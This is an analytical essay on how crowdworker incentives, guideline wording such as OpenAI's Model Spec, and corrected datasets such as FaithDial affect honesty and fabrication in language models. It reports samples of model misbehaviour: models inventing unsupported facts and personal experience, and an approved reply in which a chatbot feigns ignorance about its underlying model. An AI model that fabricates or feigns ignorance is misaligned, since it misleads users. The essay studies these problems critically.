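Researchers can measure dishonesty in a group without identifying who lied. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Suppose a six pays best and 30% of people report one. About 17% should have rolled a six, so if they all report it, the other 13% of the group lied. That is about one in six of the 83% who rolled something else.

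Siddharth Suri, Daniel Goldstein and Winter Mason ran die-roll experiments in 2011 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. According to Beck's summary, workers gave false answers for better pay, but less often when they sensed they might be caught. The workers only reported a number, so the results are evidence about willingness to lie, not about writing quality.

Invented hobbies can be detected in much the same way as lies about private die rolls, by comparing group totals rather than checking individual claims. If 25% of the writers say in their answers that they surf, but only 5% say so in a separate survey where the answer has no consequences for them, then many of the claims are invented.

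People also lie to get work. Beck describes a 2017 experiment in which workers claimed to be the parent of an autistic child about twice as often when a task required it. A developer who pays extra for answers from nurses should expect some applicants to claim falsely that they are nurses. Their answers could do more damage than ordinary guesses, because a model would learn to imitate an expert's confidence from people who lack the expert's knowledge.

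Higher pay doesn't seem to solve the problem of effort. According to Beck's review, raising the basic wage mostly gets more work done without making the labels better. Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed results. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that they improved the work, but at least three other studies did not find an improvement. Some bonuses may have been too small to notice. In *Bias in the Loop*, a labeler of average ability had about a one in ten chance of winning £0.75, an expected value of about 7.5 pence, or less than 4% of the fee. Another possible explanation is that the labelers were already doing their best. Paying for a writer's time to look something up can help only if the writer has a way to find the answer.

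Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared many incentive schemes by having Mechanical Turk workers answer questions about the content of a website. The paper's slides list fourteen schemes, including a warning that someone would review the answers, a personal appeal with a photo, payment for accuracy and a promise of future jobs. Most made little difference. The researchers say two schemes clearly worked best, a penalty for disagreeing with other workers and a method called the Bayesian truth serum, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011).

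Both made workers think about what other people would answer, and Shaw and colleagues credit this, combined with money, for the improvement. But a penalty for disagreement could discourage honesty in demonstrations. If most writers guess at a hard question and the popular guess is wrong, a writer who answers "I don't know" loses money.

### How a truth serum works

The Bayesian truth serum is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people by comparing their answers with other people's when nobody knows the correct one. Dražen Prelec introduced it in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each option. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

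score for an answer = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. To see why this favours honesty, suppose that half of all tweets offend 60% of people and the other half offend 20%. Labelers know this, but they don't know which kind of tweet they are looking at. A labeler who is offended has learned something, because offence is more likely with the first kind. The chance that the tweet is of that kind rises from 50% to

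(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

This labeler therefore predicts that 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of people will be offended. By the same reasoning, a labeler who isn't offended predicts 33%. If the tweet is of the first kind and everyone answers honestly, 60% say "offensive" but the average prediction is only 43%, so that answer scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.43), or about 0.34. If the tweet is of the second kind, 20% say "offensive" and the average prediction is 36%, for a score of −0.59. An offended labeler who says so can expect a score of 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11. The table gives all four cases.

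| The labeler's real opinion | Expected score for "offensive" | Expected score for "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Not offensive | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both labelers earn more by being honest, as long as the others are honest too. The method works because people who hold an opinion have reason to think it is more common than others expect. But it rewards honesty, not truthfulness. If the question were whether a passage supports a claim, a labeler who misread the passage would earn the most by giving the answer based on that misreading.

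The mathematics relies on large samples, but Frank, Cebrian and colleagues note that earlier research had tried the method only in small experiments. A related scheme, the peer truth serum, pays workers for matching another worker's answer and pays more when few people were expected to give that answer. Hiring more workers doesn't remove a bias they share, but *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that the peer truth serum corrected such biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

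All these methods need a short list of options, which free text doesn't provide. Two writers rarely produce the same paragraph, so each answer's share is close to zero, and nobody can predict the shares of paragraphs that haven't been written yet. Many demonstrations also have only one writer, so there are no peers' answers to compare. A developer could ask several people to answer each prompt and have labelers sort the answers into types, such as "gives a date", "gives a date with a caveat" and "admits ignorance". The formula would then work, but it would pay only for the choice of type. A writer could collect the full reward for confidently giving a date even if the date was wrong or an invented story followed it. Sorting the answers would also cost money and introduce labelers' errors.

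### Workers who let a model write

Paying for written answers gives workers a reason to have an AI model write them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% had used a model. A few weeks later, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used one.

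Two measurements from 2025 relied on pasted text as evidence of AI use, which is harder to dispute than writing style. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and compared what suspicious participants typed with what they submitted. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked people on both platforms for their views on drones and privacy. They flagged participants who both copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI.

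| When | Platform | Task | Estimated share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarising abstracts | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarising abstracts | 33–35% |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | Open questions in three studies, with deterrents | About 9% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Open questions about drones | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Open questions about drones | 83.7% |

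The drop on Prolific may reflect differences in the tasks and detection methods rather than people there giving up AI. Summarising a medical abstract takes much more work than giving a one-sentence opinion about drones. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used AI in some of their survey work. Writing demonstrations is closer to summarising than to giving opinions, so the higher figures may be the better guide.

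In their 2023 research, Veselovsky and colleagues also ran a randomized test of ways to prevent AI use, in which 720 Prolific workers wrote summaries. They combined three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle. The table gives the estimated share of AI-written summaries.

| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
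| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each cell covers only about 80 people, so gaps of a few points between neighbouring cells mean little. Across the table, though, a direct request and a hurdle together cut AI use by almost half. Asking workers to use their own words had almost no effect. Workers' reports of their AI use were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people identified as using AI by the strictest tests admitted it.

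Among summaries that looked human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept 6.2% fewer of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information. This is one of the few results showing that a single instruction changed what people wrote, in this case for the worse. One possible explanation is that some AI-written summaries in the other groups passed as human and raised those groups' scores. Summaries that the detector marked as AI-written kept 40.1% of the keywords, against 31.2% for the rest.

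When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, compared with 83.7% without the block. They had to use a different method for the new estimate because they could no longer detect pasting. The drawback of the block was that 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. On Prolific, 4 of the 50 people who received no request to avoid AI used it, compared with none of the 50 who did receive one. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance.

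AI-written answers are a problem for honesty because they record a model's confidence instead of the writer's, even though they aren't necessarily less truthful than human ones. If a developer hires a pharmacist to show the limits of a pharmacist's knowledge, a chatbot's answer shows the wrong limits. AI-written answers may also claim experience the writer doesn't have. Among Xu and Malkin's participants, suspected AI users were more likely than others to say that they had flown a drone, but they said so by ticking a box, and careless clicking would produce the same result.

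Some software can now fill in a whole survey by itself. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for such agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected them in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less everywhere else, and the agents they detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers affected the data several times as much as agents or AI-assisted answers did. Gordon works for Prolific, which made the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a trial in which the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people.

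*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants. The two sets of tests may measure different things, since someone who pastes in a chatbot's answers could fail a test designed to catch agents.

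Some AI-written answers from crowdworkers end up in datasets. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers, 38 had done so to train models. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-written answers. Most of those 44 removed the answers, but 13.6% kept them without any special treatment. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 took unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower than the others, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six, so checking for speed could miss many of them.

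No published experiment seems to have varied pay and measured AI use in written answers, but one is under way. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, with about 3,000 Prolific participants that runs until the end of December 2026. It randomly varies basic pay, bonuses, technical barriers and penalties for using AI. Each participant both writes summaries and labels data, so the trial could show whether the same payment affects people differently when they write than when they label.

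## What published guidelines and workers' accounts show about current practice

People who write demonstrations for a company work under many rules at once, whereas an experiment can isolate the effect of one. OpenAI has published parts of its guidelines since 2022, enough to show how its rules about truth have changed. These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence of what writers did, and they can't show what a model learned as a result.

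### Helpfulness in training, truth in testing

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because these were what the researchers really cared about. They left truth-first training for future work. It would have required deciding which requests a model should refuse, and they worried that the model would start refusing innocent ones too.

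Under the instructions for the final evaluations, raters were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless of two answers. They could choose the other if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loans. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

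A simple scoring rule shows what the mismatch could teach. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points. A writer whose best guess has a probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from guessing, which is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

A writer who puts helpfulness first may feel that a wrong answer does little harm. If the writer considers a wrong answer a quarter as bad as a right answer is good (c = 0.25), guessing is worthwhile whenever the guess is more than 20% likely to be right. For a rater who puts truth first, c might be 3, and the guess would have to be more than 75% likely to be right. The writer therefore includes guesses that are between 20% and 75% likely to be right, which the rater would rather not see. The model learns to make such guesses by imitating the writer, and the final evaluation only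 measures the result.

The rankings used in the later training steps were also training data, so labelers had the same priority when making them, and the rankings could not be relied on to correct the habit. Yet InstructGPT invented less than GPT-3 when working from a given text, and it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues list its faults as making up facts, failing to notice false premises, and giving long, hedging answers to simple questions.

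OpenAI didn't train a second model on data from contractors who put truth first, so these 2022 results don't rule out that InstructGPT might have been even more truthful under that rule. In another test, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. InstructGPT then tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at this. A model can therefore have the ability to decline a question without doing so by default, and a writing guideline could change the default without affecting the ability.

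### Writers who set their own questions

The contractors also wrote 11,295 (89%) of the 12,725 prompts in the fine-tuning set, and customers wrote the other 1,430. OpenAI needed requests phrased as instructions, and early customers rarely sent any. Many of the contractors' prompts were variations on one another. A contractor would write a general instruction with several examples, and the researchers made several prompts from each one by choosing different sets of examples.

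This could affect honesty even if every answer was correct. People who write a question and then answer it will usually pick one they can answer, whereas customers ask because they don't know. A dataset made mostly of writers' own questions is therefore likely to contain few that call for admitting ignorance. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often the answers admitted ignorance, but anyone with access to the data could compare the rates for writers' and customers' prompts.

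The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Part of this difference probably reflects the kinds of task in each group. Eighteen tokens is enough for a date or a category label, but it leaves little room to explain where a fact comes from or how sure the writer is.

OpenAI chose its contractors with four tests. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. The tests were a sensible way to find people who would notice offensive content. None specifically tested whether candidates could check facts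 or recognise the limits of their knowledge, although a false claim could have lowered an answer's ranking.

### What happens to skipped questions

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and their screen had a "Skip" button next to "Submit". Skipping prevents some bad guesses, but it also removes prompts that could have produced good examples of honesty. The evaluation instructions count asking for clarification as helpful when a request is too confusing. If writers skip the most confusing requests, the training data contains fewer demonstrations of asking. Some unclear prompts remained, since contractors marked about 5% of the fine-tuning prompts as ambiguous.

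The same problem would arise if writers could skip questions because they didn't know the answer. Suppose a writer receives 100 questions and knows the answers to 80. The table shows what happens to the other 20 under different rules, assuming the writer follows them and can't look anything up.

| Rule for the 20 unfamiliar questions | Finished answers | Admissions of ignorance | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
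| The writer may skip them | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| The writer must answer, and reviewers accept "I don't know" | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| The writer must answer, and reviewers reject "I don't know" | 100 | 0 | 20 |

A ban on skipping therefore doesn't harm honesty by itself, but it does when writers also have no acceptable way to say that they don't know. If writers can skip freely, an auditor would find the fewest errors, because all 80 answers are correct, but the dataset contains no examples of what the model should do when it lacks an answer. A developer could pass skipped questions to a specialist, which would add correct answers but no admissions of ignorance.

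The effects are different for labelers, who compare answers rather than write them. A labeler who has to compare two answers about an unfamiliar subject may choose the one that sounds more confident. If many do so, the model trained to predict their choices will give confident answers higher scores. Reports about working conditions in rating jobs therefore can't simply be applied to writing jobs.

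### What the contractors thought of the job

Ouyang and colleagues sent their contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and all were glad they had done the work. Seventeen thought the pay was fair, and two neither agreed nor disagreed. Six found the task repetitive, seven did not, and six were neutral.

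This report on working conditions is better than those for many datasets, but about half of the team didn't answer. If everyone who didn't answer felt underpaid, only about 43% of the 40 contractors thought the pay was fair. The people asking the questions also provided the work. Most respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

The survey also didn't ask whether contractors had time to look things up or what they did when they couldn't answer a customer's question, which are the questions that matter most for honesty. Clear instructions don't necessarily lead to more honest demonstrations, because writers who understand that helpfulness comes first will apply that rule more consistently, including when it leads them to guess.

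The contractors could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and several respondents valued this contact. As with conversational interviewing, the chat probably made difficult rules clearer, but it may also have passed on the researchers' own views.

### From instructions for workers to a public rulebook

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI stated in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ranking and reward stages that follow fine-tuning. According to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in that form, but had based parts of it on documentation from earlier human-feedback work.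 The first Spec is therefore reasonable evidence of the kind of advice OpenAI's workers received, though not of its exact wording.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats honesty at much greater length. The table compares it with the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations. Neither is a complete set of rules for writers, because the *Model Spec* was meant to describe a model's behaviour and the InstructGPT instructions were for rating answers.

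| Issue | InstructGPT evaluations, 2022 | Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness conflicts with truth | Truth usually wins, with an exception for much more helpful answers on low-stakes subjects | No lying by default, but an explicit instruction from a developer or user can change this |
| Looking things up | Not mentioned | Use search and other tools where they would make the answer more reliable |
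| "I don't know" | Not mentioned, though asking about a confusing request counts as helpful | Suitable when the model has no leading guess |
| The assistant's own life | Not mentioned, though raters should mark down invented details about the user's plans | Small talk is fine if it is unlikely to make the user think the model is human |

The 2022 rule about invented details gives the example of a user who asks for a polite reply to an email. The reply shouldn't assume that the user can't come but is free next weekend. This is the same kind of embellishment as the hidden cove in the surfing conversation, but about the user's life rather than the model's. Ouyang and colleagues listed the rule under helpfulness, not truthfulness, so a writer told to put helpfulness first would still have had a reason to avoid inventing details.

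The 2025 Spec lets a model answer "How are you?" naturally but rules out even white lies. If a user asks which president the model prefers, the Spec recommends saying that it has no personal political beliefs. "I absolutely love to surf" would be hard to defend under these rules, since it could easily make someone think they were talking to a person. A writer might still be unsure about "I love that film", which many people would take as politeness.

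The Spec also discourages answering from memory when the facts may have changed. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The recommended answer comes from a web search and names its source, while the rejected one gives a figure from the 2022 census. That figure is dated but not made up, so this standard is higher than avoiding invention. Human writers can meet it only if they have a browser and enough time.

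### How sure is sure enough?

In 2025, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes for questions that a model may get wrong. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is clearly better than a bare instruction to be helpful or truthful, because it ranks not answering above answering wrongly. But to decide what to write, writers also need to know how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, which a ranking doesn't show.

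Consider two ways of scoring the outcomes. Both follow OpenAI's order and differ only in how heavily they penalise a confident mistake.

| Outcome | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Confident and wrong | −3 | −1.1 |

With strict scoring, writers do best by declining when their guess is less than 56% likely to be right, hedging between 56% and 91%, and writing confidently above that. With lenient scoring, they do best by declining below 52%, writing confidently above that, and never hedging, because a caveat loses more points when they are right than it saves when they are wrong.

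Even if the ranking is correct, two conscientious writers could therefore follow it and produce very different demonstrations. If each writer privately chooses a scoring, the dataset will have a large writer effect. If a supervisor explains the same ranking with examples that imply lenient scoring, the whole team may stop hedging, which would be an instrument error.

OpenAI also says that the model should express doubt when doing so would or should change what the user does, and should take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. That suggests strict scoring for drug doses and lenient scoring for film trivia. In an example with a blurred photograph of a pill bottle, guessing ibuprofen and flatly refusing to answer both break the rules. The model should instead say that the label is hard to read and ask for the name of the medicine. An example like this is probably more useful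 to a writer than the ranking, because it shows that admitting ignorance can still move the conversation forward.

By default, the model should express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and give percentages only if someone asks for them. This makes answers more pleasant to read but harder to check. If a writer claims to be 80% sure in a hundred answers, a reviewer can check whether about eighty are right. "I think" has no fixed numerical meaning, so the reviewer would first have to find out how often answers with that phrase are correct, and the rate may differ between writers.

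The 2025 Spec also makes one of its two main honesty rules easier to override than the other. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying, but the rule about expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", which context alone can override. For instance, the model might drop its caveats because a user sounds impatient, even if the user didn't ask it to. An unjustifiably confident answer fails the definition of honesty as matching one's degree of confidence, just as a lie does, but these rules make it much easier to excuse.

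### When "I don't know" is the lie

Some of the answers that OpenAI recommended in 2025 are deliberately dishonest. In one example, a developer has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and instructs it to claim ignorance if users ask which model it runs on. When a user asks, the approved reply is that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. The claim to be unsure is false, because the developer's instructions state that Fred runs on GPT-4. OpenAI justifies this by saying that the model should follow the developer's instructions without enforcing truthfulness, though it warns that a developer who misleads people in this way may be breaking its usage policies.

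The Spec makes a similar exception for confidential information. When even a refusal would reveal some of it, the model should answer as if it didn't know. OpenAI considers lying worse than refusing but better than revealing the secret, and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

These examples make it harder to measure honesty by counting admissions of ignorance. An auditor who saw only Fred's reply would probably count it as honest. A model trained on that reply could learn the intended exception if the prompt included the developer's instruction. If someone removed the instruction while preparing the data, the model would learn to feign ignorance about itself whenever a user asked. Auditors and developers therefore need the full prompt, including any part that users don't see.

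### Guidelines that change while the answers remain

A guideline can change faster than the data written under it. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI included the principle that a model shouldn't try to change anyone's mind. In one example, the model had explained the scientific consensus to a user who still insisted that the Earth was flat. The ideal response was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model wasn't there to persuade them. Given the earlier explanation, this reply wasn't false, but it dropped the subject. OpenAI was unsure about the principle and asked for comments on it. By October 2025, OpenAI wanted a model that was willing to disagree respectfully and didn't change its stance just to agree with the user.

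If a developer keeps reference answers from both periods, the model learns from some writers who gave way and others who stood firm, all following the rules in force when they wrote. An auditor would find the writers inconsistent, but the cause would be the change in rules. Ouyang and colleagues also revised their instructions during the project whenever they found them confusing or inconsistent.

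OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec rests on faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Faithfulness" here means doing what people really want, not keeping to a source. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation of its approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

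This definition is closer to honesty than to truthfulness, and human writers can't demonstrate it reliably because their uncertainty doesn't match the model's. The new Spec also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", a smaller change that may help writers. People also work as assistants, so a writer speaking as GPT may be less likely to mention a favourite beach than one speaking as an assistant.

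OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. This would be a serious weakness in guidelines for writers too, because writers need help with questions like how to state a date they are 60% sure of, not with whether they may invent a court ruling.

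Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A reviewer can check whether an answer breaks a rule against white lies, but rules can't cover every case. A description of an honest character covers more cases, but each writer may interpret it slightly differently. A developer could measure the effect on consistency by giving each kind of guideline to a random half of its writers and comparing how much answers vary between writers in each half.

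### How much people still write

OpenAI has changed how it describes the Model Spec's purpose since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) presents the Spec mainly as a document for people, including users, developers, researchers, policymakers and OpenAI's own employees. The Spec sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants but not every detail of how OpenAI produces it, so it can't be used to estimate what share of today's demonstrations people write, or how many of those writers are experts.

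The March article suggests that some behaviour no longer depends on written guidance. Earlier models needed advice to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, whereas newer ones learn to do this through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also mentions deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Such methods allow a written rule to influence a model without a writer having to demonstrate it.

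Honesty may be harder to teach this way than showing one's working. A program can check the result of a calculation and reward the steps that led to it, but many questions have no such check. OpenAI lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among several behaviours that often need different training techniques. It also published a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, and reports that its models' compliance has improved over time. A small part of that improvement comes from testing older models against newer rules. The overall trend doesn't show whether better demonstrations, better rewards or more capable models were responsible.

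OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the text, or accidentally teach something the text doesn't say. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. So even if every writer followed a perfect guideline, the model might not be honest.

Academic datasets are often poorly documented as well. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported that people had labeled or checked the data. They judged quality management good or excellent in most of these projects but subpar in 30%. Few papers mentioned training the workers or running a pilot study, and many didn't properly explain who the workers were or describe the annotation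 process. Some projects may have run pilot studies without mentioning them, so these findings partly reflect how fully projects reported their work.

Klie and colleagues focused mainly on labels, and measures of agreement are usually no use for written answers. For example, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time when comparing model answers, but that figure doesn't show whether two of them would have answered a customer's question with the same degree of confidence.

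A developer could learn much more from its own records by storing the version of the guidelines with every reference answer. Whenever a rule changed, it could compare what the same writers produced on similar prompts in the weeks before and after. This would take almost no extra work and would give a rough test of how the old wording had affected the answers. It would be less reliable than random assignment, because writers gain experience and other things may change at the same time.

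## Correcting the reference answers and retraining the model

Researchers can test how faulty reference answers affect a model by correcting the answers, training the same kind of model again and comparing the results.

### Models that invent more than their writers did

In 2022 Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the conversations they had audited, and the same two students judged 200 replies from each. GPT-2 was a general language model from 2019. DoHA processed the source and the conversation separately. CTRL was a version of GPT-2 trained with labels showing whether each training reply avoided the first person, reused the source's words and followed from the source, so the researchers could ask it for replies with all three properties. The table gives the results for Wizard of Wikipedia.

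| Who replied | Fully unsupported | Partly unsupported | Unsupported in total | Supported but ignores the partner | Supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

GPT-2's total was 19 percentage points higher than the writers'. (The paper's text describes this as a rise in fully unsupported replies, but its table shows that those rose by 46 points.) The writers usually mixed the source with their own material, while GPT-2's replies mostly didn't use the source. When a user asked what it thought of cinematography, its reply included a claim to have practised photography for over 15 years.

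With 200 replies in each group, chance is unlikely to explain GPT-2's increase, but it could explain DoHA's. GPT-2 also exceeded the writers by about 15 points on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat.

CTRL does well when judged only on unsupported claims, but 42.0% of its replies ignored the partner, mostly by copying large pieces of the source. Only 19.5% were both supported and relevant, a smaller share than in the writers' replies. A developer who measures only faithfulness could therefore end up rewarding a model for copying encyclopedia text.

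A model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would have given about 62% unsupported replies. Dziri and colleagues offer several explanations for the excess but did not test them. During training, a model always continues the writer's words, but in use it continues its own, so one invented detail can lead to another. Imitating both good and bad references may also make its behaviour unstable. It may also have learned some of this behaviour from internet text during pretraining.

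They also suspect nucleus sampling, the method their program used to choose words. At each position, it keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 60%, then picks one of them at random. They suggest that the correct reply may often be the most probable one, and that random choice leads the model away from it. But nucleus sampling can also exaggerate a common habit. If 62% of the writers' replies began with "I" and the model had learned this proportion exactly, "I" would be the only word kept, and the model would start every reply with it.

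### Rewriting the wizards' replies

To make FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had workers edit 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers rewrote the wizard as a bot that followed three rules. It could give only information that the source supported. It had to put that information in its own words and keep the conversation going. If the source didn't contain an answer, the bot had to admit that it didn't know and then offer something that the source did contain.

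For each reply, an editor first recorded whether it contained unsupported content, what kind, and whether the partner had prompted it. The editor then rewrote the reply if necessary, along with the partner's next message if that no longer made sense. Editors also had to add content to empty replies such as "That's nice". They changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies and 28.1% of the partners' messages.

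The editors were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada. After an entry test, they did a pilot round of about 60 tasks. The researchers emailed them about their mistakes and dropped those who did poor work. During the main round, a linguistics student checked about ten tasks per worker each day. The ten editors who remained earned $1.70 per task, which took about six minutes, plus a bonus of $35 to $40 for every hundred tasks completed successfully.

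Paying by the task gave editors a reason to call a reply faithful, because a faithful and relevant reply needed no rewriting. They don't seem to have taken this shortcut often. They marked 71.4% of the original replies as unsupported, close to the 74.4% that four other crowdworkers had found in the earlier audit.

Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful, compared with 20.9% of the originals. The 20.9% leaves out empty replies and those that ignored the partner, so a fairer comparison is the share of replies with unsupported claims, which fell from 71.4% to 5.6%.

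The edited conversations also contain many admissions of ignorance. A linguist examined 400 replies from 45 conversations and found unanswerable questions in 48% of the conversations. In those conversations, editors had turned about a third of the wizard's replies into admissions of ignorance. Half of these admissions were replies to factual questions, 30% to personal questions and 20% to requests for opinions.

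These admissions are faithful to the source, but they may not be honest when a model makes them. The rule is about what the source contains, usually a single sentence, not what the model knows. In one edited reply, the bot says it has no recommendations for rap artists and turns to rap's West African origins. A model trained on thousands of pages about rap could probably recommend someone, so it would be making a false claim about itself.

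### What the corrected answers taught

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on either the original or the corrected data. Three people rated each of 200 replies per model, all to prompts from FaithDial. The table gives the share of replies with unsupported claims.

| Training method | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8% | 23.2% |
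| Control labels, as in CTRL | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Loss truncation, which skips the references the model finds least likely | 42.5% | 24.2% |
| Contrastive training, which teaches the model to tell faithful replies from distorted ones | Not tested | 19.9% |

Correcting the data reduced unsupported claims by 32.6 percentage points, far more than either special training method achieved on the original data. Once the data were corrected, the choice of method made little difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original data and then on the corrected data brought the rate to 20.9%, only about five replies in 200 better than training on the corrected data alone.

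With the corrected data, raters' scores for T5 rose from 2.97 to 3.63 out of 4 for cooperating with the partner, and from 1.72 to 2.33 for being engaging. When asked whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, the contrastively trained version replied that it was a bot and couldn't be a paramedic, then described the job.

Models don't always amplify the faults in their training data. After training on the original data, T5 made unsupported claims in 55.8% of its replies, which was below every estimate of the rate in that data. After training on the corrected data, it still made them in 23.2% of its replies, about four times the rate in the edited references. Different people made these judgments under different procedures, so the comparisons are rough, but imitation of writers who invented things evidently doesn't explain all of T5's unsupported claims.

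The improvement carried over to conversations from other datasets. Dziri and colleagues compared T5 trained on FaithDial with versions trained on each dataset's own conversations. On Topical-Chat, the FaithDial version made unsupported claims in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for the version trained on Topical-Chat. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. Raters found the FaithDial version slightly less cooperative on both datasets. On unedited Wizard of Wikipedia prompts, the rates were 24.2% and 48.0%, so the improvement in the main test didn't depend on edited prompts.

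### What else changed

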